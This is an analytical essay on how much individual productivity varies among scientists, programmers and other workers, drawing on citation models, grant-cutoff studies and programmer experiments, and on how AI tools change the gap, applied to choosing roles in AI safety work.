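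Luck may also average out more slowly than the Q model assumes. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) adds periods in which a person's work does unusually well. If good papers come in runs, 28 papers count as fewer than 28 independent draws, and luck has a larger effect on the career total. Still, the division into a personal factor and luck seems to apply beyond physics. Sinatra and colleagues found the same patterns in six other disciplines, and *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) fits the model to creative work with similar results.

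Q is hard to use in a career choice because estimates of it come late. The estimation error falls below 10% after 20 papers, and an early estimate identifies future Nobel laureates better than total citations do. But the model uses citations counted ten years after publication, so, as Daniel and Todd note, an estimate from someone's first six years of work is available only after sixteen years. The predictions also miss more often than the model implies: for about 40% of the scientists who went on to write more than 70 papers, the h-index predicted from the first 20 was off by more than two standard deviations, compared with an expected rate of about 5%.

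### Research, engineering, policy and operations

Research has most of the features that produce large differences between people. One person often does many steps of a project, and a long career gives her enough attempts for luck to average out. If Ruth knew that her Q was in the top 1%, she could expect about three times the average citations per paper. She would also need to publish unusually many papers to approach the sevenfold advantage of the most-cited physicists.

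In engineering, the prediction depends on who uses the code. An engineer who maintains one part of a model-training system works under O-ring conditions, because a fault in her part can spoil an experiment that everyone else did correctly. Reliable work is valuable there, but a good engineer can't be many times as reliable as a competent one. An engineer who writes a tool that every safety team adopts is closer to Rosen's singer, and her measured output could be enormous even if the next-best tool is nearly as good.

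Luck probably matters more in policy work than in the other roles, because a policy specialist may get only a few chances to influence a major law. Nobody has measured how much luck and personal differences vary in policy, but if they vary as much as in physics, luck would explain about two-thirds of the differences in results between people who had three such chances each. Cumulative advantage also seems likely, since officials tend to call the adviser who helped them last time. A strong start in policy could therefore be worth more than Ruth's abilities alone would suggest, but a successful record after two or three bills would be weak evidence of how good she is.

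Routine operations work fits the O-ring model best. Research stops when payroll fails or a visa is late, so the job is important in a productive organisation. But most competent people get these tasks right, so personal fit can't rise far above 1. Someone starting an operations team in a new organisation, by contrast, has to choose the right hires, set up the finances and win the researchers' trust, and these steps multiply much as Shockley's do. Ruth's advantage in operations is therefore likely to be larger in a new organisation than in one that already runs well.

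## Whether the differences come from skill or luck

Researchers can't separate skill from luck using citation counts alone, so some have looked for cases in which luck differs but skill stays the same. Examples include one song competing in several separate markets, and two grant applicants with nearly identical scores on opposite sides of the cut-off. Others have checked whether people who do well early also do well later.

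### The same songs in eight markets

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants chose which songs to hear, rated them from one to five stars, and could then download them. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other group also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. Salganik and colleagues split this second group at random into eight "worlds", and participants saw only the downloads from their own world. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

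A song's share of the downloads differed more between the eight worlds than between random halves of the group that chose independently, which suggests that quality alone did not decide success. Downloads were also more unequal in each world than in the independent group. In the first version of the experiment, the songs appeared in random positions on a grid. In the second, the site listed them in order of popularity, and success became more unequal and harder to predict.

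Quality still affected how well a song did. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's share of downloads in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. The best songs also had the least predictable market shares, so quality seems to have done more to prevent failure than to determine how big a hit a song became.

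Researchers can see citation counts much as the participants could see download counts, so luck may well affect how often an individual paper is cited in a similar way. The experiment is weaker evidence about careers, because each band had only one song, while a physicist writes many papers and luck largely averages out over them. Luck would not average out if one early success improved the prospects of all the later papers.

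### Applicants just above and just below the line

Grant competitions make it possible to test whether the differences come from skill or luck. Reviewers score the applications, and the funder supports the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good, so if their careers then diverge, the grant is the likely cause.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied the main Dutch grant programme for young scientists, whose first grant gives recent PhDs €250,000. They compared the two lowest-ranked winners of this grant with the two highest-ranked losers. Later, 26% of the narrow winners won a mid-career grant, against 10% of the narrow losers. Not counting the first grant, the winners had collected about €180,000 more on average after eight years, over twice as much as the losers.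 Applicants with neighbouring ranks on the same side of the cutoff did about equally well, so differences in ability probably don't explain the gap.

Part of the gap arose because losers were less likely to try again. Only 40% of them applied for a mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners, and this wasn't because they had left academia or moved abroad. These figures imply success rates of 44% for the winners who applied and 25% for the losers who applied. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a grant, closing a little under a third of the gap. Reviewers may have favoured people with an earlier grant, or the grant may have given the winners time to write better proposals.

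Early luck brought the narrow winners money and better posts. After 10 to 16 years, 28% of them were full professors, against 19% of the narrow losers. But Bol and colleagues found no measurable jump in publications, citations or h-index at the funding cutoff.

In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) followed junior scientists in the United States who had applied for an R01, a National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant worth $1.3 million over five years on average. They compared 561 applicants just above the funding cutoff with 623 just below it. The two groups were alike on all ten characteristics compared, including earlier publications and citations.

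Among those who stayed in the NIH system, winners and losers published about the same number of papers over the next ten years, but the losers' papers were cited more. In the first five years, 16.1% of the losers' papers were hits, meaning they were in the top 5% by citations for their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The losers' papers also averaged 18.8% more citations in that period and 11% more in the next five years, although the losers had received about $270,000 less from the NIH in the first five.

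Wang and colleagues checked whether the people who failed had moved to newer topics, found better collaborators or changed institutions, but none of these explained the gap. They suggest that failure taught these people something or made them more determined.

### The people who quit

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. The Dutch study found that narrow winners later got more money and posts, while the American study found that narrow losers got more citations per paper, and a researcher can easily have less money but better-cited papers. Both studies also found that narrow losers were less likely to apply again. Wang and colleagues estimate that one near miss added 12.6 percentage points to the chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system.

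The two studies still differ on the quality of the work, and it matters here who is being compared. Bol and colleagues compared the output of applicants whether or not they applied again. Wang and colleagues' main comparison covers only people who later applied for or received another NIH grant. If rejection mostly drives out people whose work is going badly, the rejected applicants who remain will have better papers even if they learned nothing from rejection.

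Wang and colleagues tested whether the departures explained the gap. They removed the winners with the fewest hits and the most papers until the same proportion remained in both groups, and the losers still did better. The losers and winners who stayed also had similar records before they applied. Wang and colleagues concluded that the departures explained at most part of the gap.

But this test can fail when winners and losers leave for different reasons. Suppose there are 100 narrow winners and 100 narrow losers, all writing equally many papers. In each group, half the people have hits in 18% of their papers and the other half in 9%. Thirty winners leave for reasons unrelated to their work, so the hit rate among the rest is still 13.5%. Forty-two losers leave, all from the weaker half, which raises the hit rate among the rest to 16.8%. Removing 12 of the weaker winners makes the groups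 equal in size but raises the winners' rate only to 14.4%. The remaining losers still have a higher hit rate, although nobody learned anything from rejection. The losers' earlier records may not reveal that the weaker ones left, if the two halves differ only in how their work went after the decision.

The departures could also reconcile the American result with the Dutch one. With the same invented leaving rates and the hit rates that Wang and colleagues actually found, the 58 remaining losers would write almost exactly as many hit papers as the 70 remaining winners. The losers would gain in quality what they lost in numbers, and the total would show no jump at the line. (This assumes that the people who left wrote no hit papers, which is too harsh, since someone can leave the NIH system and keep publishing.)

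The Dutch finding is safer to rely on because it doesn't depend on who stayed. Someone in Ruth's position learns very little about her ability from narrowly winning or narrowly missing a research grant. Job titles can mislead her too, since the narrow winners in the Dutch study became professors more often without having produced more.

### What a prize does for papers already in print

A scientist's reputation could also earn her more citations even without extra funding. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) measured this using appointments to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives leading American life scientists prestige and large research budgets. It looked only at papers written before the appointment, because neither the budget nor the prestige could have improved them.

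They paired 3,636 papers by future appointees with 3,636 papers by scientists who had won a less important early-career prize. The papers in each pair had appeared in the same journal in the same year, with about the same number of authors and nearly identical citations up to the appointment. Any gap in citations that opened afterwards was therefore probably due to the new status.

The overall gap was small. Papers published two or more years before the appointment gained nothing. Those published the year before it received 92 citations over the next ten years, 35% more than the 68 their counterparts received. The gain for these recent papers was about twice as large in less prestigious journals, and also larger for younger and less-cited scientists. Azoulay told MIT News that the award doesn't add much to a paper in *Cell*, *Nature* or *Science*. Reputation seems to matter most when readers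 have little other evidence of quality.

An extra 35% on one year's papers could explain only a small part of the sevenfold lead that the top 1% of physicists have over the average. But the 35% comes from comparing scientists who had all already won some prize. The gap in attention between a well-known scientist and an unknown one may be much larger. In the music experiment, where other people's choices made a clear difference, all the bands were unknown.

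### Whether early performance lasts

Ruth needs to know whether early results predict later ones, whatever the reason. In *Once highly productive, forever highly productive?*, Kwiek and Roszka (2022) traced the careers of 2,326 Polish full professors back to their first posts. Their measure of productivity gave more weight to articles in high-impact journals. Of those in the most productive class as assistant professors, 52.6% were also in it as associate professors, and 50.8% of the most productive associate professors were also in the top class as full professors. Hardly anyone moved between the top and bottom classes.

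If the top class is a fifth of the professors, chance alone would have kept 20% of its members there. Staying rates of just over 50% then correspond to a correlation of about 0.6 between productivity at one career stage and the next. That is high for a forecast of anyone's work, but almost half of the top group still drops out at each step.

Some of this persistence may come from cumulative advantage rather than ability. The sample also includes only people who reached the highest rank. It leaves out those who started brilliantly and then gave up, and those who were never promoted, so the correlation among all new researchers could be higher or lower.

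A test taken before the career starts avoids much of this problem. Daniel and Todd report a 2018 study in which Agarwal and Gaulé followed participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils with a maximum score of 42. Each additional point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations in later life. These percentages compound, so a 20-point lead corresponds to about 1.7 times as many publications and 2.4 times as many citations.

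High scorers may do better partly because they get into better universities. Agarwal and Gaulé also compared people who competed in the same year and earned their PhDs at the same university, and the relationship was almost as strong. It held among participants who went on to a mathematics PhD, so low scorers choosing other careers can't fully explain it. A gold medallist was about a hundred times as likely to win a Fields medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, as someone with a PhD from a top-ten programme.

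Early tests can distinguish between people even at the very top of the ability range. Daniel and Todd cite a study of two groups, of 320 and 259 people, who scored in the top 0.01% for verbal or mathematical ability before age 13. By 40, they had achieved at least as much as people from the top 1% had by 50.

### How unequal the forecasts are

These studies allow a rough estimate of how much of the inequality in output someone could have forecast. The table calculates the spread of forecasts by multiplying the spread of output by the correlation. The first three rows use the spread of 0.87 for physicists' career citations.

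| What the forecaster knows | Spread (σ) of the forecasts | Output of the top 1% by forecast, as a multiple of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, in hindsight | 0.87 | 7.3 |
| A physicist's exact Q, the stable personal factor in her citations | 0.65 | 4.7 |
| Productivity at the previous career stage (correlation of 0.6) | 0.52 | 3.6 |
| An Olympiad score at school, for mathematicians | 0.44 | 3.0 |

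The second row is higher than Q alone would give because physicists with a high Q also tend to write more papers. No forecaster could know Q exactly, so this row is closer to an upper limit than to a realistic forecast. The third row applies the Polish correlation to physicists, who may be more or less predictable than the people it was measured on. The last row assumes that Olympiad scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points.

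The people who look best in advance should thus produce about three to five times the average, while those who turn out best produce seven times the average. This agrees with the guess in 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* that predicted output is still heavy-tailed in some important fields, but less so than past output.

The same article claims that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply expected output several times in a field such as scientific research. That looks too high. Even in hindsight, physicists at the 90th and 95th percentiles have 1.5 and 2 times as many citations as those at the 80th. With a forecast as good as the one in the third row, going from the 80th to the 95th percentile multiplies expected output by only about 1.5.

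80,000 Hours also advises people who are unsure whether a tail is heavy or thin to lean towards heavy, because averaging the two still leaves a heavy tail. But the average is less extreme than the heavy tail alone. If Ruth thinks her forecast is equally likely to be worthless or as good as the one in the third row, a place in the top 1% gives her an expected fit of 2.3 instead of 3.6.

Daniel and Todd's direct evidence for heavy-tailed forecasts comes from science, mainly physics and mathematics. In other fields they found traits that correlate with success, but no measure of how unequal forecasts based on those traits are. In Sweden, for example, the median chief executive of a large company is in the top 17% of men in cognitive ability, but very few of the men in that group run a large company. Daniel and Todd report no comparable measurements for policy or operations staff, so Ruth can't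 assume that a forecast of her success in those jobs would be as good as one based on a scientist's record.

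## Output differences among programmers and in other jobs

Scientists are easy to study because they leave publication records, but many people in AI safety write software, run organisations or work on policy. Of these groups, programmers are the best studied. Many people believe that the best programmers are ten times as productive as ordinary ones. If that were true, an outstanding engineer should stay in engineering even when another role is nine times as important.

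### Where the tenfold programmer came from

The belief goes back largely to an experiment with 12 programmers. *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968) tested whether programmers fix errors faster at a terminal (online) or when they hand in a program and wait for the results (offline). The programmers, who had seven years' experience on average, each wrote one program to solve algebraic equations and another to find the way through a maze. Each debugged one program online and the other offline, where results took two hours to come back.

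Debugging was faster online, but the differences between people attracted more attention. On the algebra program, the slowest person spent 170 hours debugging and the fastest spent 6, a ratio of 28 to 1.

Dickey pointed out in *Programmer Variability* (1981) that the slower of the two programmers worked offline in machine language, while the faster one worked online in a high-level language. The hours also included time spent waiting for results, so offline test runs added to the total regardless of the programmer's skill. After allowing for the language, the type of access and earlier experience with online work, Dickey attributed a ratio of only 5 to 1 to the programmers themselves.

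Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, compared only people who had worked in the same mode, which reduced the ratio from 28 to 1 to 14 to 1, or 9.5 to 1 without the machine-language programmers. The 28 to 1 figure had already spread because the best-known report of the experiment left out the raw data. A panellist mentioned the figure at a NATO conference in October 1968, and the trade press and textbooks copied it from there.

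Construx's *Origins of 10X* still defends the tenfold claim, arguing that the 1968 data support it even after allowing for their flaws, and Prechelt agrees that the corrected ratios are still roughly an order of magnitude. But these ratios compare the best programmer with the worst, and the large ones in the 1968 data usually come from one very slow person. Sackman and colleagues were more interested in the slow programmers. They warned that one poor performer could use up as much time as 5, 10 or 20 good ones, and recommended finding ways to screen such people out.

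The ratio of best to worst is also a poor guide to personal fit. If programmers' speeds are log-normally distributed with a spread (σ) of 0.5, the fastest of 100 is typically about 12 times as fast as the slowest but only about three times as fast as the average.

### Larger groups on the same task

Prechelt also collected working times from experiments in which 614 people did 61 software tasks. The typical person in the slowest quarter of each group usually took two to three times as long as the typical person in the fastest quarter. The standard deviation was about half the mean. On a log-normal curve this corresponds to a spread of 0.47, and the top 1% produce 3.2 times the average.

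Most of these people were computer science students, who probably differ less from one another than working programmers do. Some may also have finished early by handing in worse work. But Prechelt cites a 1984 field study by Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister that found similar differences among professionals. They gave the same task to 166 developers from 35 organisations, and the typical person in the slower half took 1.9 times as long as the typical person in the faster half.

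In *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, Jørgensen accounted for quality by returning unsatisfactory solutions to the developers for more work. Across 21 tasks, the faster half of the developers were 2.44 times as productive as the slower half, and the standard deviation was 55% of the mean, which corresponds to a spread of about 0.51. A log-normal curve was among the best fits to the data.

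Jørgensen found no sign that productive developers pull further ahead as they gain experience. This is evidence against cumulative advantage in programming, at least when everyone gets the same task. At work, good engineers may still receive better projects and more help.

*Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) gives a higher estimate, concluding that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones. It bases this on one of Prechelt's later data sets, in which the ratio between the 90th percentile and the median is 3.7. If the percentiles refer to working times, though, the 90th percentile is a slow programmer, and the ratio shows how much longer slow programmers take than the median programmer. The data also come from a comparison of seven programming languages, so part of the difference may again be due to the language.

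### The same programmer on different tasks

A programmer could finish one task quickly because of a good day or a lucky idea. Nichols (2020), in *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity*, separated this kind of variation from lasting differences between people. He used records from courses that the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University ran between 2000 and 2006. The 494 programmers, most of them professionals, all wrote the same ten programs in C, and each program took two hours or more.

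On single programs, the slowest programmer sometimes took 55 times as long as the fastest. But the same people were rarely the best or the worst each time. When all 494 programmers were ranked on each program, a programmer's best and worst ranks were 249 places apart on average, and 482 of them beat the average time at least once. About half of the variation in working time was between programmers, and the other half was within the same programmer from one program to the next.

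The middle half of the programmers typically took between 0.6 and 1.25 times the average time, which corresponds to a spread of about 0.54 on a single program. If lasting differences between programmers account for half of the variance, those differences have a spread of about 0.38. The top 1% then produce 2.6 times the average in the long run, compared with 3.7 times on a single program. Jørgensen found that less of the variation, about 30%, was within the same developer. The same calculation from his data shows the top 1% producing 2.9 times the average in the long run.

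Nichols concludes that the best programmers are hard to identify. Even after ten programs, he could confidently place a programmer who ranked in the top 5% only in the top 20%. His results seem to justify more optimism. If half of the variance in speed comes from lasting differences between programmers and the rest is independent from task to task, a person's speed on one task correlates at 0.71 with their long-run speed, and their average over ten tasks correlates at 0.95. An engineer who completes three or four short work trials could therefore learn a good deal about how fast she is at that kind of work.

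Written tests may be less useful. Sackman and colleagues gave their programmers a test of programming knowledge. Scores correlated with class grades among trainees but had no detectable correlation with performance among experienced programmers. The study had only 12 experienced programmers, so it could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

### Work that a speed test leaves out

Giving programmers the same task makes their output comparable, but it leaves out the decision about what to build. For example, an engineer might save her team two months of building a new system by noticing that it can answer a research question with data it already has. That may be more time than she could save by typing code twice as fast, but a timed exercise wouldn't measure it.

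This may explain why some claimed differences in value are far larger than the measured differences in speed. A Google executive once claimed a 300-fold gap between programmers. A blog post in Communications of the ACM notes that he meant their value, which could depend on their knowledge of the business, rather than how much code they wrote. The post says there is little reason to believe even the tenfold claim about productivity.

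Differences might be greater on larger projects, where people have more decisions to make. Jørgensen mentions a web development project that one developer did well in less than a week, while others took several weeks or months. However, Prechelt found no tendency for variation to increase with task length, though most of his tasks took hours rather than weeks.

Workplace records include the larger decisions but have other problems. Jørgensen describes a 2012 study by Bryan that covered 12 years of work by almost 200 programmers on one company's software. The most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, and one person completed 8.3%, roughly 16 times the average. If output follows a log-normal curve, the 77% figure implies a spread of about 1.4, nearly three times the spread in the experiments.

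Much of that could reflect how long people worked on the software. Someone who stayed for all 12 years would complete four times as many tasks as an equally fast colleague who left after three. Some programmers worked on it only part-time, and the tasks presumably differed in size. The study therefore shows that a few people can do a large share of a company's work, but not that they worked 16 times as fast.

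A much larger study, *No Silver Bullets* (Flournoy, Lee and Wu, 2025), measured cycle time rather than output. Cycle time is the time from opening a ticket (a request for a piece of work) to completing it. The study used records of 11,398 contributors at 216 organisations in 2022, before AI coding agents could have changed the results much. People who coded on more days a week or completed more code changes had somewhat shorter cycle times. Most of the variation, both between people and within the same person, remained unexplained, and a single observation was a poor guide to a person's typical cycle time.

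Flournoy and colleagues conclude that organisations should improve the whole system of work rather than focus on individuals. Skill may account for part of the unexplained variation between people, so their data don't show that individuals matter little. But cycle time is a poor measure of skill. A ticket can wait days for a colleague's review, and the best engineer on a team may have long cycle times because she gets the hardest tickets.

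### Jobs from mail carrier to physician

Psychologists have measured output in a much wider range of jobs. A 1990 meta-analysis by John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Michael Judiesch found that people's output varies more in more complex jobs. The second column of the table gives their results, and the other two columns are calculated from it. For low- and medium-complexity jobs, those calculations assume a bell curve, which fitted the data. Daniel and Todd report that output in high-complexity jobs, such as attorney or physician, didn't follow a bell curve, so for these jobs the table gives values for both a bell curve and a log-normal curve.

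| Complexity of the job | Standard deviation, as a share of average output | Output at the 99th percentile, as a multiple of the average | Average output of the top 1%, as a multiple of the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Medium (such as cook) | 32% | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| High | 48% | 2.1 to 2.6 | 2.3 to 3.1 |

The last column differs from the figures Daniel and Todd give. They write that the top 1% produce 3% to 3.7% of the total in low- and medium-complexity jobs, which is 3 to 3.7 times the average. Both figures are twice what a bell curve with these standard deviations implies, so they seem to have doubled them by mistake. The top 1% of long-career physicists write 4.0 times the average number of papers. That multiple is about twice the corrected one for the top 1% of cooks, whereas it would be nearly the same as the uncorrected one.

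The programmers in the experiments varied about as much as the high-complexity group. Their standard deviation was 50% to 55% of the mean, compared with 48% for that group. Results on a single task include some luck, which averages out over a longer period.

### The dispute over the bell curve

Some management researchers think bell curves in job performance mostly come from how psychologists measure performance. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, looked at 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. Their measures included published articles, award nominations, votes and home runs. They concluded that individual performance follows a power law. In all 54 academic fields they examined, a power law fitted the number of articles per author better than a bell curve did.

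They left out ratings by supervisors, because employers often tell supervisors to spread their ratings along a bell curve. Analysts have also removed or adjusted the figures for exceptionally good salespeople before calculating statistics. A rating scale can hide large differences even without such adjustments. If the average rating is 3 and the maximum is 5, nobody can score more than 1.7 times the average.

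O'Boyle and Aguinis compared the power law only with a bell curve, which was an easy test to pass. The researchers in their data had all published at least one article in a leading journal, and the average was about 1.9 articles. Most of these counts are close to the minimum while a few are much higher, and a symmetrical curve can't match that pattern. A log-normal curve might have fitted as well as the power law, but they didn't report that comparison.

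In 2014 Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied that many of the heavy tails come from the choice of measure. Their opponents, Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues, summarise the reply in *Cumulative Advantage* (2016). Beck and his co-authors define performance as what people do at work rather than the results, and conclude that performance in this sense follows a bell curve. They accept that the 2012 measures were far from bell-shaped.

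The way performance is measured can create a heavy tail. Suppose the quality of 1,000 actors follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10% of the mean, and a jury nominates the best five for an award. The top 0.5% then receive all the nominations, although their quality averages only about 29% above the mean.

So both kinds of measure can partly determine the result. Daniel and Todd give this literature little weight because they consider its overall conclusion, that the shape depends on the job and the measure, obvious, and they doubt the statistical methods behind the more specific claims.

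O'Boyle and Aguinis measured results rather than behaviour, and results matter more for choosing a role because impact depends on what the work achieves. But a count of results also includes results from opportunities that would otherwise have gone to somebody else. Aguinis and colleagues give the example of an American football player who catches more passes because his earlier catches persuaded the quarterback to throw to him more often. Without him, a teammate would have caught some of those passes.

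### Conditions that make the tail heavier

Aguinis and colleagues then compared 229 data sets to see which jobs have the heaviest tails. A power law was more likely in jobs that were more complex or gave workers more autonomy. It was also more likely where a few people can take most of the available output, and where earlier output makes further output easier to produce. An established travel agent, for instance, gets repeat bookings with much less effort than a new agent needs to find a first customer. A ceiling on output made a power law less likely.

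Most of the same conditions were also associated with a larger share of exceptionally productive people. The exception was complexity, which Aguinis and colleagues don't list as having this association. Complexity may therefore make outcomes more unequal without increasing that share.

The evidence for ordinary jobs is probably thin. The data included sales and manufacturing, but had only about 600 more observations than the 2012 study, and most of the observations are presumably of the same researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. The comparison also can't show that changing a job would change the tail of its output distribution, because jobs with a lot of autonomy may attract people who already differ more from each other.

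### What carries over to AI safety roles

None of these studies measured people at AI safety organisations, so any figure for those roles must come from similar work elsewhere. The programming experiments probably carry over best, because much AI safety engineering also consists of writing code, testing it and finding errors. For defined tasks like these, a fit of about 2.5 to 3 seems reasonable for someone in the top 1%. It could be considerably higher for an engineer who decides what to build, or whose tools make every later experiment easier, but the only large ratios come from workplace records that mix speed with time spent on the job.

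An engineer's productivity may also depend partly on her employer. Nichols mentions DeMarco and Lister's claim that organisations differ in performance almost as much as individuals do. If so, a programmer who was twice as fast as average at a well-run company could lose much of that lead elsewhere.

Routine operations work, where performance soon reaches a ceiling, probably resembles the medium-complexity jobs. If Ruth turned out to be in the top 1%, her fit would be about 1.9. Her forecast fit would be lower, because with a correlation of 0.4 between forecast and performance, people who look like the top 1% in advance produce only about 1.3 times the average. On that forecast, she would choose operations only if she believed research was less than 1.3 times as important. Running a department or setting up a new organisation is more like the high-complexity jobs, where the top 1% produce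 2.3 to 3.1 times the average.

Policy work is the hardest to place. It has several of the conditions that Aguinis and colleagues associate with heavy tails, because advisers often choose their own projects and can reuse contacts from one bill to the next. The nearest occupation in the meta-analysis is probably attorney, which would again suggest a fit of 2.3 to 3.1 at the top. But that figure describes how much work people complete. An analyst who writes three times as many briefings as her colleagues may influence the law no more than someone who writes one briefing that a minister uses.

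## How AI tools change the gap between stronger and weaker workers

Nearly all the measurements of unequal output so far come from people who worked without AI, but few programmers still work that way. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which over 70% of developers reported using AI every day.

A tool that raises everyone's output by the same percentage leaves the spread (σ) and each person's personal fit unchanged. The gap narrows only if weaker workers gain a larger percentage, and it widens if stronger workers do.

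### Customer support

AI tools have narrowed the gap most clearly in customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a large software company as it introduced a chat assistant that suggested replies. Workers got access at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. On average, the assistant raised issues resolved per hour by 15%. Managers chose who got access first, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

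Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked workers by their speed, the share of issues they resolved and customer satisfaction. With an AI assistant, the least skilled fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour. The most skilled fifth had no significant gain, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. If the top fifth had been twice as productive as the bottom fifth, the assistant would have reduced their lead to about 1.5 times. If productivity is log-normal and the gain declines evenly with skill, the standard deviation of log productivity falls by about 0.11. A fall from 0.5 to 0.39 would reduce the output of the top 1% from 3.4 to 2.6 times the average.

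The assistant probably helped weaker workers by passing on the methods of the best ones. New workers with the assistant performed as well after two months as those without it did after more than six. Some of the improvement lasted even when a technical fault cut off the suggestions, so workers seem to have learned from them. Counting only the issues that the best workers resolve themselves misses part of their contribution, because their methods now also help their colleagues.

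In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, AI suggestions also disrupted the work of top performers. The suggestions improved conversations with customers without resolving more of the underlying problems.

### Programmers

The evidence that AI narrows the gap is much weaker for programmers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, covering 4,867 developers. The companies gave some developers access to GitHub Copilot earlier than others. At the time (2022 and 2023), Copilot suggested code as developers typed. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). The standard error was 10 percentage points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

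In a trial at Microsoft, recent hires who used Copilot increased their output by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, and longer-serving developers by 8% to 13%. But recent hires aren't necessarily weaker programmers. When Cui and colleagues instead split developers by how many pull requests they had completed before the trial, the less productive half gained 33% and the more productive half 24%. Those gains would reduce the ratio of the more productive half's output to the less productive half's by only 7%. The trial was too noisy to distinguish any of these differences between groups from chance.

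Coding agents, which can write a whole change by themselves, may have a different effect. Researchers studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 2.1 times as many as before, though the researchers attribute only about a 1.5-fold increase to AI.

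The study compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of colleagues whose use didn't change. Output rose by 27% among ordinary engineers, 42% among senior engineers and 39% among staff engineers, the next rank up. Senior people gained more, the opposite of the pattern at Microsoft, but again the differences were not statistically significant.

Unequal use of AI could widen the gap even if every user gains the same percentage. At one company, early adopters were nearly two standard deviations more productive than other developers before they started using AI. Heavy users later pulled further ahead of light users. This may partly be because productive people have more work to give to AI, so it doesn't prove that heavy use caused their lead.

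The gain also depended on the age of the software project. Output rose by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the increase could have been due to chance. This may help explain why METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found a slowdown in early 2025. In its trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), as METR (2026) reports in a follow-up.

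The follow-up trial began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours without it.

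Neither METR trial can show whether AI narrows the gap between stronger and weaker workers, because both recruited only experienced developers. AI slowed developers down in the first trial, which would suggest narrowing when combined with the gains of less experienced programmers in other studies. But the follow-up suggests that experienced developers no longer lose time by using AI.

The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) finds the gains concentrated among inexperienced developers and in new projects, while He and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Science* by Daniotti and colleagues that found the gains went mostly to experienced developers. Better models may have changed who benefits, but none of the studies in *Vibe Coding* compares model generations while keeping developer experience and task difficulty the same.

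### Deciding which advice to follow

AI can widen the gap when people have to decide which of its suggestions to use. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a five-month experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. A randomly chosen group could ask a GPT-4-based assistant for business advice.

Otis and colleagues found that the AI assistant had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done over 15% better. If both estimates are right, the ratio of the stronger group's performance to the weaker group's rose by about 28%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but chose to follow different parts of it.

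A support worker handles many problems that colleagues have already solved, so copying a good answer usually works. A shop owner has to work out which of ten reasonable suggestions suits her shop, and she may lose money if she chooses badly. Research is more like the shop owner's problem, at least when someone is choosing a project.

People may also get better at using AI, so some of the widening may be temporary. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), an experiment in education, found that gains depended on how well people could work with the AI, and that brief training reduced the differences without lowering average performance.

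### Execution and judgement in research

The best-known claim about AI and scientists comes from a 2024 preprint by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He claimed that an AI tool helped the best materials scientists at a large company far more than their colleagues. MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it has no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, so the paper is not evidence that AI widens the gap.

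Without good trials on scientists, we have to infer the effect on AI safety research from which tasks agents take over. Suppose a researcher's output is her judgement (choosing good questions and recognising whether the results are right) multiplied by her execution (writing the code and running the experiments). If agents execute equally well for everyone, only differences in judgement remain, so the gap narrows.

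The opposite prediction is that judgement will matter more, because each good decision will direct much more labour. This is right in absolute terms. If every researcher gets ten times the labour and produces ten times as much, the difference in output between a good researcher and a poor one also grows tenfold. But someone who produced three times the average still does, so the extra labour increases the importance of the role and leaves her fit at 3.

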